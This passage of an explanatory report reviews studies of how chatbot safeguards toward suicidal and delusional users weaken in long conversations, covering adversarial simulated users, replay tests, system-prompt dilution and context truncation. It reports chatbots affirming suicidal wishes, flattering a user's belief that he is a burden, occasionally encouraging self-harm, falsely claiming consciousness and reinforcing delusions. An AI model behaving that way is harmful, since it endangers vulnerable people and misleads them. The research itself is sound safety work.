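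*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticizes the study by Nicholls and colleagues for covering only five models, using a script that adapted to the chatbot's replies, and leaving out delusions about the AI itself. The adaptive script matters little for comparisons between models, since all five received the same finished transcript. The conversation also does touch on AI, because the assistant in it claims to be conscious. A more serious problem is that the study used only one invented man and, in nearly every case, one reply per message. When the researchers generated five more replies from Grok to the same message, four affirmed a suicidal wish and one hedged.

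That was their only message about suicide. It expressed the wish metaphorically, and they sent it only with the full conversation history, so it can't show whether any model responds differently to suicidal users as conversations get longer.

### A user who does not give up

The largest measured declines come from tests with simulated users. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three models that anyone can download: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. They used two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice that should come from a professional and one for information about building weapons. Neither concerned suicide. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and the safety classifier Llama Guard labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

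Salmani and Lewis found that 85% to 100% of replies were safe at the first turn, depending on the model and the request. The range was 38% to 61% at the assistant's sixth reply (depth 11) and 15% to 44% at its fifty-first (depth 101). They count depth in single messages, with the opening request at 0. Most of the decline happened over the first six replies, when the share of safe replies fell by 39 to 57 percentage points. It fell by another 16 to 23 points over the next 45.

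Sampling error can't explain a drop of this size. In the short conversations, each side wrote two alternative messages at every step, which produced 2,048 branches in each of ten runs, and the researchers scored every reply on every branch. For the long ones, they ran 2,500 separate conversations per model and request. They report the rate at each position rather than the share of conversations with any failure, so longer conversations don't inflate the figures by giving a model more chances to fail.

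Salmani and Lewis also ran the classifier on the simulated user's messages to check whether the user had become more forceful over time. The classifier rated a growing share of these messages as safe while the assistant's replies kept getting worse, which suggests that the assistant was responding to the accumulated history and not just to the latest message. They acknowledge, however, that a message can look harmless on its own and still pursue the original request. The conversations also continued after the first unsafe reply. Once a model has given part of a harmful answer, an ordinary follow-up question may produce another unsafe reply, so the low figures at depth 101 partly reflect much earlier failures.

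These percentages shouldn't be applied to someone in despair using ChatGPT or Claude. The simulated user is determined to get something the model has refused, whereas Tomas isn't trying to get past any safeguards. The models are also small compared with commercial ones, and only Llama Guard rated the replies, with no human check. The experiment does show that a model can pass a single-message test almost perfectly and fail most of the time fifty replies later, at least under pressure from the user.

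### The app and the model behind it

All the replay tests above sent text to models through the API, which may not reproduce what users get. When Moore and colleagues replayed their logs to GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, 50.3% of the new replies were delusional, against 86.2% in the logs. Some of that gap was inevitable because the researchers had deliberately picked windows in which something had gone wrong, so new replies would usually look better. The rest may come from things the replay left out, such as ChatGPT's system prompt and memory.

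*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) directly compared ChatGPT with the API versions that OpenAI offers for evaluating its chat models. The researchers ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half in ChatGPT and half through the API. A language model, Kimi K2, played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. In the ChatGPT half, research assistants copied every message between the two models by hand. The assistants and another grader scored each reply for protective behaviors, such as pushing back, and harmful ones, such as reinforcing a delusion.

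GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in ChatGPT, and it referred users to outside help 40 times more often in ChatGPT. GPT-5 did somewhat worse in ChatGPT than through the API, but the difference was smaller. An API test can therefore overstate or understate harmful behavior in the app, and researchers can't correct for the error without testing the app as well.

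The timing of the referrals is the closest independent match to what OpenAI described in its August 2025 post. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the user to help at about the same overall rate, but GPT-4o's referrals started high, peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's started low and increased through most of the conversation. GPT-4o's safeguards may have been weakening, or the model may have treated one or two referrals as enough, although that would be a poor approach with a user whose beliefs were becoming more extreme.

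Twenty turns is short compared with the conversations in the lawsuits. The testers also used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep one conversation from influencing the next, so they couldn't examine persistent memory. The two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviors. The simulated user sometimes behaved oddly. In one conversation it kept chatting while claiming to have called the 988 crisis line, then to be riding in an ambulance, and then to be at the hospital, and GPT-5 responded positively throughout.

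Results also go out of date, even when a model's name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API tests of GPT-5 from early October 2025 with August results from the same set of opening messages. GPT-5 had shown roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as protective behavior in August, and the proportions were about reversed in October. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, which may be the reason.

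### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI published its most specific claim about long conversations on October 27, 2025, two months after it admitted the problem. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a new set of difficult long conversations, drawn from real-world scenarios that OpenAI chose because models were likely to fail on them. The company estimates that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on this set, but it doesn't say how long the conversations were, how many it used or what counted as reliable. The chart's caption refers to conversations "asking for instructions for self-harm or suicide". If the 95% covers only those requests, it measures whether ChatGPT withheld instructions, not whether it kept guiding people toward help, which is the behavior that declined in the replay of real logs.

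OpenAI also tested the update on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, without regard to length. Its automated graders found that the new version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of them, against 77% for the August version. Clinicians who compared the new version with GPT-4o on 630 responses counted 52% fewer undesirable answers. Across the mental health categories, two clinicians reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. The automated scores must therefore partly reflect the judgment built into the graders.

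OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), one of the company's reports on safety tests of its models, gives a narrower measure, which is how often the model avoided producing content that OpenAI's policies forbid. The score rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on conversations about self-harm intent, and from 80.5% to 89.0% on requests for self-harm instructions. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The choice of cases also favors the newer model. Some of the old model's failures were due to chance, so even an equally good new model would score higher on cases chosen for those failures. The improvement may well be real, but some of it would have appeared without a better model.

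OpenAI said in the GPT-5.1 system card that these offline tests, which are separate from its measurements of live use, are closer to a worst case. They typically use very long conversations that include undesirable replies from earlier models, so they are effectively replay tests. OpenAI has since added simulated users, and its GPT-5.6 system card has a section on mental health tests with "adversarial user simulations". In May 2026, the company reported further gains from its work on tracking context.

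Even a low error rate affects many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Altman put weekly users at 800 million that month, so this would be about 1.2 million people.

Anthropic has published separate results for single messages, multi-turn conversations and replays. In the December 2025 post that describes its classifier, Anthropic gave the share of appropriate responses on suicide and self-harm for its models at the time:

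| Model | Single message, clear risk | Multi-turn conversation | Replay of real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (older) | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 99.3% on single messages. The replayed conversations came from users who had shared them through Claude's feedback button, and older Claude models had written the assistant's side, sometimes badly. The replay column measures how well a model recovers from those older models' mistakes, and Opus 4.5 scored higher on it than on the ordinary multi-turn test.

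Opus 4.1's fall from 97.2% on single messages to 56% in multi-turn conversations is probably due in part to conversation length, but the two tests also have different standards. Anthropic's examples of single messages with clear risk are requests for details of methods from someone in crisis, and the right answer is fairly obvious. In the multi-turn test, Claude also has to ask clarifying questions, offer resources without being overbearing, and avoid both refusing too much and revealing too much. A model could lose many points on these criteria as early as the second turn. Measuring drift would require multi-turn scores by position in the conversation, and Anthropic reports only the total.

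All the figures in the table come from tests without Claude's system prompt, because Anthropic wanted to see the model's own tendencies. Users of the Claude app do get the system prompt, and Anthropic has come to depend on it. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company reported "some regressions" in how the model responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm. It said it had largely dealt with these by changing the app's system prompt and was working on a fix in training. The prompt change protects people who use the app, but people who use the same model through another company's product get whatever instructions that company wrote.

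In its later system cards, Anthropic reports little change between models in longer conversations, though the results cover all kinds of harmful requests, not just self-harm. In July 2026, it found that Claude Opus 5's multi-turn behavior was in line with Opus 4.8's. In September, it found that Mythos 5.1's multi-turn behavior was about as good as Mythos 5's, although the new model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. These comparisons are reliable within one card, where Anthropic runs both models through the same tests, but less so across cards, because the tests change. Anthropic wrote in the Claude Sonnet 5 card that it had updated its multi-turn tests to keep pace with new kinds of misuse.

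### Why the figures can't be ranked

These percentages can't be compared directly, because each test defines failure differently and uses its own selection of conversations. Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.5 at 86% on multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, while Opus 4.7, a later model, discouraged self-harm in only 47.4% of the replies that Moore and colleagues scored. That difference doesn't show that the later model is less safe. Similarly, OpenAI reported 95% on its difficult long conversations and 91% on its difficult conversations in general, but this doesn't show that length makes ChatGPT safer.

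Tomas's turn 120 shows how much the result depends on what a test counts as failure. He wrote that his sister would have an easier life without him, and the model praised his insight without challenging the belief. The judge in the replay of real logs would probably count that reply as failing to discourage self-harm. Anthropic's multi-turn graders would probably mark it as inappropriate too, since it neither asked a question nor offered a resource. A test of whether the model gives out instructions would not include the exchange, because Tomas didn't ask for any. Llama Guard might well have classified the reply as safe. Depending on the test, the same reply could count as a failure, count as a success or be left out, and a company could honestly publish any of those results.

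The choice of conversations matters as much. OpenAI and Anthropic use histories in which older models had already gone wrong, Moore and colleagues use the logs of people who say chatbots harmed them, and Salmani and Lewis use a simulated user who never backs down. All of these are harder than an average conversation, by an unknown amount. Lengths are also difficult to compare, because Salmani and Lewis count single messages, Kirgis and colleagues count pairs of messages, and the two companies don't report lengths for the scores above.

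OpenAI's "over 95% reliability" could mean that 95% of replies were acceptable or that 95% of conversations contained no failure, and OpenAI doesn't say which in its post. If 5% of replies are unsafe and failures are independent, fewer than one in 100 conversations of 100 replies would contain no unsafe reply. If instead 5% of those conversations contain an unsafe reply, about one reply in 2,000 is unsafe, a failure rate about a hundred times lower.

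## How earlier messages come to outweigh safety training

A model's weights are the same at message 300 as at message 1, so if its replies become less safe, the cause is how it responds to a longer conversation. The same weights can produce a protective reply in a short conversation and a careless one in a long conversation.

Longer conversations could be more dangerous for four reasons. Developers may have trained the model mostly on short exchanges. The system prompt becomes a smaller part of the text as the conversation grows. The model tends to continue its own earlier replies, including any in which it gave in to the user. And when the context window fills, the software may cut or compress the oldest messages, which may include the user's first mention of suicide.

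### Training on short exchanges

If most of the example conversations in safety training are a few turns long, the model mainly learns how to respond when a person states a risk with little other text around it. The trained response may be weaker when a remark about death comes after 50,000 tokens of conversation about rent, job applications and old bands, because training would rarely have included conversations like that.

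This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't give the length of their training conversations in the posts that describe their work on suicide and self-harm. The evidence is indirect. In the tests by Nicholls and colleagues, a longer history made some models riskier and others more protective. All of them process text in broadly the same way, so length alone doesn't force a model to get worse. Differences in training are the most likely reason the models differed.

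Another sign comes from agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that lengthening the context with padding shifted their refusal rates unpredictably, and some models refused significantly more often. This is what one would expect if developers had not trained the models to behave consistently at such lengths, though it doesn't prove it.

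A proper test would give two copies of one model safety training, one on short conversations and the other on long ones, and compare them at turn 100 of a conversation. Academic researchers could do this with an open model, but only the developers could do it with ChatGPT or Claude.

### A shrinking share of the text

To compute each new token, a model gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes. This is called attention, and the weights add up to 1:

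a_j = exp(s_j) ÷ Σ exp(s_k)

Here a_j is the weight on token j, s_j is a score for how relevant that token is at this point, and the sum runs over all tokens in the text. Every new token adds to the sum, so the weight on an old token falls unless its score rises.

If all the scores were equal, the system prompt's share of attention would be its share of the text. A 1,000-token system prompt would get half the attention in a 2,000-token text and 1% in a 100,000-token one. In the hypothetical chat with Tomas, which reached about 60,000 tokens, it would get less than 2%.

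Real attention scores are not equal. Suppose the model gives each token of the system prompt ten times the weight of any other token. The prompt then gets 91% of the attention in the 2,000-token text and about 9% in the 100,000-token one. For the prompt to keep half of the attention in the longer text, each of its tokens would need 99 times the weight of any other token. Uneven attention can therefore protect an instruction for a long time, but the model has to favor it more strongly as the conversation grows. A model also has many attention heads, which each compute their own weights, and some may give the instructions a lot of weight while others give them almost none. The prompt's share of the text is therefore only a rough guide to how much attention it gets.

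In the classic study of fading instructions, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French. For each round, they then replaced the user's message with a fixed test question and had the chatbot answer it. Across 200 conversations, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its system prompt as the rounds went on. It also began to follow the instructions given to the copy playing the user, which it could only pick up from that copy's messages.

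Li and colleagues also measured a smaller LLaMA2 model's attention to its system prompt. If every token received equal attention, the prompt's share would fall slightly with each new token. In the attention head they plotted, the share stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They suggested that most of the drop comes from the other speaker's text, which differs from what the model would write itself. They noted that attention and obedience fell together, which does not prove that one caused the other.

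Newer models still show the decline, though the best show less of it. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in simulated conversations of 50 turns. In the simplest version, the user set one rule about form or style in the first turn, such as avoiding pronouns. The share of replies that followed the rule fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last, and by no more than 12% for the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites similar results from Robinette and colleagues (2026), who found that compliance fell with length across several model designs. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its long-running models retain instructions less reliably.

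In another version of the experiment, Canaverde and colleagues had the user replace the old rule with a new one every ten turns. Each time, compliance returned to its first-turn level, even at turn 41, and then fell again, often faster than before. The decline therefore depended on how old the rule was, or how much text had been added since the user gave it, and not on the models becoming worse at following rules in general.

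Experiments that change attention directly give better evidence on cause. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) gave small models two different prompts followed by identical text, then measured how much their internal states still differed. Any difference had to come from the prompt. It shrank roughly as t^−α, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was between about 0.55 and 0.7 in most layers of the trained models. At α = 0.6, text 64 times as long leaves about 8% of the original difference. If the difference shrank in inverse proportion to length (α = 1), less than 2% would remain.

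Xiang then raised the attention scores of the prompt to cancel the dilution, and most of the fading disappeared. In a small chat model told to answer only in French, a similar boost raised the share of long answers entirely in French from 31% to 94%. This is good evidence that dilution causes instructions to fade in these models. But Xiang is a single independent researcher, the models are tiny by commercial standards, and the measurements stop at about 2,000 tokens. Xiang also found that attention weights can mislead, because trained models put a lot of weight on the first token and on punctuation-like markers that carry little information about the prompt.

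Dilution can weaken the system prompt, which includes Anthropic's guidance on sensitive conversations, and the user's earlier disclosures. It can't weaken safety training directly, because that training is in the model's weights, not in the text. When Tomas writes at turn 2 that on some nights he would rather not wake up, that sentence cues the trained response. By turn 120 it is a few dozen tokens out of nearly 50,000.

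*LongGuard* (2026) reports how often safety classifiers detected unsafe content as texts grew longer. When the added text was harmless, the detection rate fell from 76% at about 250 tokens to 25% at 32,000. When the unsafe passage was repeated to fill the space, the rate fell only from 85% to about 68%. Most of the loss in the first test therefore came from dilution, and a smaller part from length itself. A chat model isn't a classifier, and the unsafe passages were not disclosures of suicidal thoughts, but a single worrying sentence in a long, ordinary chat is the same kind of problem.

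### Earlier replies as a pattern to follow

Before any safety training, a language model learns to predict how a text continues. If one speaker in a transcript has agreed with the other ten times, the most likely eleventh reply is another agreement. Safety training counteracts this tendency in some situations but doesn't remove it. Once the assistant has replied to a dark remark without addressing it, that reply becomes part of the text and makes a similar reply more likely the next time.

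In Xiang's experiments, after the small models had written 512 tokens freely, a simple program could still tell which language the prompt had been in with 81% to 84% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. It could no longer detect finer differences between prompts, such as a changed detail or a paraphrase. The language remained detectable because each new word followed text already in that language. The test used only three short scenes, but the general principle is that an instruction can fade from the model's internal state and still have a lasting effect through the replies it shaped early on. Whether that effect helps or harms depends on whether those replies were protective.

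The assistant's own earlier behavior can't be the whole explanation, though. When Moore and colleagues held constant how often the assistant had already shown a behavior, a longer history still made GPT-5.4 less protective. The weakening may also level off. *Drift No More* (2025) reports that models' departure from what users had asked for did so in text-rewriting tasks and simulated conversations. The decline that Salmani and Lewis measured was similar, steep at first and then slower. If drift does level off, most of the extra danger at turn 300 compared with turn 100 would come from exposure.

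Other text in a conversation can also change a model's answers, even when the model has conceded nothing. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task that added text to their context, and asked the same question again. ("Beliefs" here refers only to the models' answers.) In some tasks, another model argued against the first one for up to ten rounds. In others, the model only read long documents or researched a topic.

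After ten rounds of debating moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model, GPT-5 had changed its stated answer in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. GPT-5 changed its answer in 72.7% of cases when the other model used deliberate persuasion techniques. Reading alone had a smaller effect, with stated answers on political questions changing in between 6.7% of cases (GPT-OSS-120B) and 27.2% (Grok 4). Removing the sentences most relevant to the question did not consistently reduce the change, so the models seem to have responded more to the general slant of the text than to particular facts.

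Geng and colleagues also tested the models' behavior by having them choose between actions that implied a position. After the debates, both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed their choice in about 40% of cases. Under persuasion, stated answers changed mostly in the early rounds, while the change in behavior kept growing as the conversation got longer. Asking a model partway through a chat whether it would still protect a suicidal user might therefore be misleading.

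These percentages are not failure rates. The researchers chose safety questions on which models from different companies disagreed, so the answers may have been easy to change. Some changes made the answers safer, because Claude often refused a request and then persuaded the other model that it was harmful. A model can also change its answer by chance when asked the same question twice. Tomas is not trying to change the chatbot's mind, so the reading results are the closest to his case, and those effects were modest. Geng and colleagues say the underlying mechanism remains unclear.

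### The same distress with and without a delusion

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a model goes along with a false belief for several turns and the user then becomes suicidal. The researchers created 30 fictional users from 40 documented cases in which chatbots had reinforced delusions. Another language model played each user in 16-turn conversations with six chatbots, for a total of 4,200 conversations.

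Each conversation moved from casual talk through mild and moderate distress to four final turns in which the person spoke of self-harm, suicide or harming others. Every invented person appeared in two equally distressed versions, but only one had a delusion, such as believing that the chatbot was conscious, that they were in an exclusive relationship with it, or that they had a divine mission. Both versions started with the same casual turns, so later differences came from the delusion and how the chatbot had responded to it.

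An AI judge scored each reply, with at most three earlier turns for context. On safety questions it agreed well with trained human annotators (a reliability score of 0.72 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect). One score recorded whether the reply directed the person toward professional or social support. This is the share of replies in the final phase that did so:

| Model | Distress only | Distress and delusion |
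|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 49% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 42% | 12% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 6% |

The two commercial models were almost perfect in both versions, while OLMo and Qwen nearly stopped offering help when the person was delusional. The share of OLMo's chats with at least one offer of help in the final phase fell from 66% to 22%. The failures were worst when the person described their suffering in religious terms.

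A reply could also point to help while going along with the delusion. The larger Llama model offered help more often to delusional users, yet 41% of all its replies to them went along with the delusion to some degree. The figure was 53% to 61% for the three weakest models and below 5% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. But Claude was more dismissive of people's feelings than GPT-5.5.

The weaker models recognized the user's distress when prompted to assess it before replying. They rated distress in the final phase as moderate, the highest level available, in at least 88% of turns, with or without the delusion. Aquilina and colleagues call the failure to act on this recognition a recognition-intervention gap. The ratings are evidence against dilution as the cause here, because the models could still identify the warning signs when asked. However, the ratings may overstate what the models would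 notice unprompted, since the prompt listed suicidal thoughts as a sign of moderate distress.

They attribute this to "narrative debt", meaning that each time the model accepts a delusional premise without challenge, it becomes harder to step outside the story later, when the person is in crisis. To test this, they counted how many replies in a row had accepted the user's premises just before each turn in the final phase. In the delusional conversations, the model intervened less after longer runs (correlation −0.44). After four or more such replies, it offered help in 24% of delusional turns, compared with 60% in the conversations without a delusion.

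This evidence is weaker than it looks. The correlation covers all six models, and the ones that accept premises most readily also seldom offer help. That difference between models would produce the correlation even if nothing built up within any single conversation. Every conversation was 16 turns long, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of length. How quickly distress escalated made no detectable difference. The delusional user also described the crisis in delusional terms, and a weak model might have failed on that message with no history at all. Narrative debt is a reasonable hypothesis that a replay test could check.

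The researchers tested several ways to make the four open models respond more safely. In most of them, the model first wrote an assessment or a piece of advice, which the software then inserted into the system prompt. An assessment of the user's distress nearly doubled the odds that a reply would offer help (odds ratio 1.88). For users without delusions, it also cut the odds of a harm-enabling reply to about a third (odds ratio 0.36). For delusional users, those odds were almost unchanged (0.36 × 2.69 ≈ 0.97).

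Adding an assessment of whether the user was delusional, together with advice on how to respond, worked best. It multiplied the odds that a model offered help by 1.91 and was the only addition that clearly reduced agreement with delusions. Advice alone had no clear effect. Even with both, the models didn't respond as they did to users without delusions. They were also poor at making the assessment. OLMo missed 80% of delusional turns, and the small Llama model wrongly flagged 62% of non-delusional ones.

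Because the simulated user reacted to each reply, conversations with different additions soon diverged, and part of each effect may come from the different messages that followed. The researchers recommend repeating the comparison on fixed conversation histories. The result still matters for protecting suicidal users, because these models needed to know more than that someone was distressed. They also had to be told what else was going on and how to respond.

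### When the first messages drop out

Safeguards can also weaken because the model no longer receives earlier messages. When a conversation outgrows the context window, the software often uses a sliding window, which removes the oldest messages as new ones arrive. It normally resends the system prompt every time, so the user's opening messages disappear first. For someone like Tomas, those include the disclosure, and the model then can't take it into account, however good its training.

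Tomas's chat is too short to fill even a 200,000-token window, but heavier use could fill one. The Raine family alleges 650 messages a day. If those all went into one chat, then at 400 tokens a turn they would fill that window in about a day and a half and a million-token window in about eight days.

A summary that replaces old messages keeps some of their information, but which information it keeps depends on its purpose. A note written to help with Tomas's job search could easily record his first evening as "user is tired and looking for work". A summary can also do harm through what it includes. When Aquilina and colleagues had models summarize the conversation before each reply, the odds of offering help fell by about 40%, and agreement with delusions tended to rise. They think this happened because the summary repeated the user's delusional account inside the system prompt, where the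 model gets its instructions. Their test added the summary to the conversation without removing the old messages, so it shows only that a summary can mislead.

Chat software cuts or compresses long conversations. How often this removes a suicidal user's first disclosure is unknown, because it depends on each product's context window and summarizing method, which companies can change without notice. Researchers can also confuse this loss with dilution when they test models. Canaverde and colleagues used a sliding window when conversations exceeded a model's limit, so the rule may no longer have been in the text for some of the late failures.

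### Whether late messages are simply harder

A rival explanation is that the messages themselves become harder to handle. People in a crisis often disclose more as they go on, so by turn 120 they may be sending messages that any model would handle badly, even at the start of a new chat.

Harder messages can't be the whole explanation for the changes found in several of the studies above. Li and colleagues asked the same question at every depth, Geng and colleagues asked the same question before and after, and Moore and colleagues kept the recent messages and added older ones. All of them still found changes. But the first two didn't test replies to suicidal users, and the self-harm result from Moore and colleagues comes from the conversations of six people.

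The experiment that would settle it is a replay test with the final message held constant. Researchers would collect messages that call for a protective reply and send each one to the model many times, after different histories:

- no history at all
- a long, harmless conversation about other things
- the real conversation that led up to the message
- the same conversation with the assistant's earlier replies rewritten to be protective
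- the same conversation without the user's first disclosure

If the model fails on a message equally often after every history, the message itself is hard. If harmless padding alone makes the reply worse, the likely cause is dilution or training on short exchanges. If the reply is worse after the real conversation than after the rewritten one, the model is continuing its own concessions. If removing the disclosure makes the reply worse, the same can happen to a user when the software cuts the oldest messages.

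Researchers would need roughly 290 independent replies for each history to reliably detect a change as large as the one Moore and colleagues found, from 30% to 41% of replies failing to discourage self-harm. The replies should be to many different people, because replies to the same person tend to fail together.

Choosing the messages is the difficult part. "My sister would have an easier life without me" needs a careful reply in any conversation. A question about who could look after a dog doesn't, unless the person has already said that he would rather not wake up. The right reply to a question like that depends on the history, so a model that always gives the same answer would fail in one of the two cases. Human graders would have to decide how the model should reply to each message after each history before they saw any of its replies.

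## How closeness and agreement change the model's replies

Tomas never asks for anything harmful. By turn 120, he and the assistant have shared jokes and stories about his old band, and the assistant has encouraged him for a hundred turns. Praise for his insight fits the conversation so far, even though he has just written that his sister would have an easier life without him.

Rapport is the familiarity, shared language and apparent closeness that build up between a user and an assistant. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. Good friends have rapport with little sycophancy, but in a language model the two often grow together because the model tends to continue the pattern of its earlier replies.

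Steady affirmation usually does no harm. A man who is nervous about a job application, for example, can use encouragement. But if he says he is a burden, the remark can look like modesty or self-knowledge, and the model may praise it as it has praised everything else. To ask what evidence he has for the belief, the model would have to disagree with him for the first time in the chat.

The assistant's role in the conversation can change too. If Tomas writes that nobody else understands him and the assistant accepts the compliment, it takes on the role of someone who understands him better than his family does, and replies that fit this role will keep him close. Suggesting a crisis line at turn 2 is ordinary help, but at turn 120 the same suggestion can seem like a friend backing away, so a model trained to please people is more likely to leave it out.

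Rapport also affects Tomas. He may tell the assistant things he would tell nobody else, which could give it better evidence that he is in danger, but he may also feel less need to call his sister. A chatbot could do harm in this way even if its replies never got worse, and no test of its replies would detect the harm.

### Nineteen people's conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public record of such conversations. It analyzes the same 391,562 messages that DelusionEval draws on, from 19 people (DelusionEval counts 18), one of whom died by suicide.

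The researchers defined 28 behaviors, such as expressing romantic interest or claiming to be conscious, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check every message for them. On average, the chatbot affirmed or encouraged the user in 65% of its messages. In 17 of the 19 logs, it claimed at least five times to understand or support the user in a way that other people didn't. The chatbot therefore helped create the confidant role that is common in these logs.

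Messages expressing suicidal thoughts were rare by comparison. Gemini flagged 81 user messages, and two researchers who read them all confirmed 69. Only three people sent five or more such messages, so the figures below describe a small number of people. For each behavior, they give the share of the 69 messages after which the chatbot showed it at least once within the next three messages, normally two chatbot replies with one user message between them. The last column shows how many of ten sampled labels human annotators confirmed.

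| Chatbot behavior | After a suicidal message | Labels confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the painful feelings | 66.2% | 5 of 10 |
| Discouraged self-harm or pointed to help | 56.4% | 7 of 10 |
| Encouraged or facilitated self-harm | 9.9% | 3 of 10 |

The 9.9% figure has drawn the most attention but is the least reliable of the three. It represents about seven cases, and if only three in ten of those labels were right, the true number would be about two. That accuracy rate may not apply to these cases, though, because the annotators' sample came from all 106 messages with the label, most of which did not follow a suicidal message. One disputed example was about a resurrection ritual.

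The 56.4% figure is more reliable, and it matters more to the question of whether safeguards weaken. After more than four in ten suicidal messages, neither of the chatbot's next two replies discouraged self-harm or mentioned outside help. The chatbot acknowledged pain more often than it discouraged self-harm, so in at least one case in ten it sympathized without doing either. We would expect this if validation had become the normal reply. But Moore and colleagues don't report whether these failures came early or late in a conversation, so we can't tell from the figure whether the safeguards weakened.

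The data may leave out indirect statements altogether, because Gemini used a strict cutoff to identify suicidal messages and, as the researchers acknowledge, people use many euphemisms for suicide. What Tomas wrote about his sister might not have been counted.

### Which behaviors occurred together

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was conscious. After a user treated the chatbot as a person, it was 2.3 times as likely to make such a claim. Affection and false claims of consciousness seem to occur together, and the claims make the relationship harder for users to end, because leaving a companion they believe is conscious is harder than closing an app.

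However, the comparison is with the average message across all the logs. Some conversations were romantic throughout, and in those both sides would express affection often, whether or not one message prompted the next. To show that a user's affection triggers the chatbot's, the researchers would have to compare messages within the same conversation.

Moore and colleagues also estimated how much longer a conversation continued after a message with a given behavior:

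log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁(behavior present) + β₂(fraction of conversation completed) + ε

Raising e to the power β₁ gives the ratio of the remaining length with the behavior to the remaining length without it. The ratio was above 2 for romantic interest from either side and above 1.5 for chatbot messages that misrepresented the chatbot as conscious. These behaviors could keep people talking, but people who already talk for hours could also be the ones who fall in love, and the equation can't be used to distinguish these explanations. The researchers write that the topics could "promote or result from" excessive use.

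In a companion study, *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to separate statistically people's influence on the chatbot from its influence on them. They found that people had a strong but short-lived influence on the chatbot's delusional content, while the chatbot's influence on people lasted longer. Over time, the largest influence was that of the chatbot on its own later messages. If closeness works the same way, a single tender message from a user could set a tone that the model then maintains by itself. But they studied delusions, not closeness, and a statistical model of existing conversations can't rule out causes it doesn't include.

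### What a self-selected sample cannot show

All 19 people, or their families, came forward because something had gone wrong, and many belonged to a support group. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. Someone whom a chatbot had persuaded to call a friend had no reason to send in a log. So the study can't show what share of chatbot users are harmed, or what share of suicidal users get a bad reply.

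A less obvious problem is the lack of a comparison group. Flattery is common in these conversations, but it might be just as common in the chats of people who came to no harm. If so, it could still endanger a vulnerable few, but it wouldn't explain why these 19 people fared worse than other users. The logs also lack diagnoses and measures of mental health over time, and many omit part of the person's history with chatbots.

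The sample does establish that these failures happen to real people, at length, with a chatbot that hundreds of millions were using.

### Measuring distance from the assistant character

Researchers can't tell from chat logs whether closeness changes something inside the model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such a change in three models that anyone can download: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Three of the five authors worked at Anthropic.

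The researchers started from the idea that a language model can play many characters because it learned from text by and about all sorts of people. Later training, in this view, teaches it to play one of them, the helpful assistant. Persona drift is a model's movement away from that character during a conversation. The researchers measured it using activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces for every token it processes.

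The researchers used another model to help draw up 275 roles, ranging from tutor and consultant to ghost and hermit. They wrote five system prompts for each role and asked every role the same 240 questions, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They also collected 1,200 answers from each model speaking as itself.

A judge model then sorted the answers by how fully the model had taken on the role, and the researchers dropped roles with fewer than ten usable answers. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one list of numbers, or vector, for each role. The Assistant Axis is a difference between averages:

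v = ā − (1 ÷ R) Σ r_k

Here ā is the average activation when the model answers as itself, r_k is the average when it fully plays role k, and R is the number of roles it fully played. The vector v points from the other characters toward the assistant. Multiplying each number in a reply's activations by the matching number in v and adding the results gives a single number, the projection, which is high when the model is close to its assistant character.

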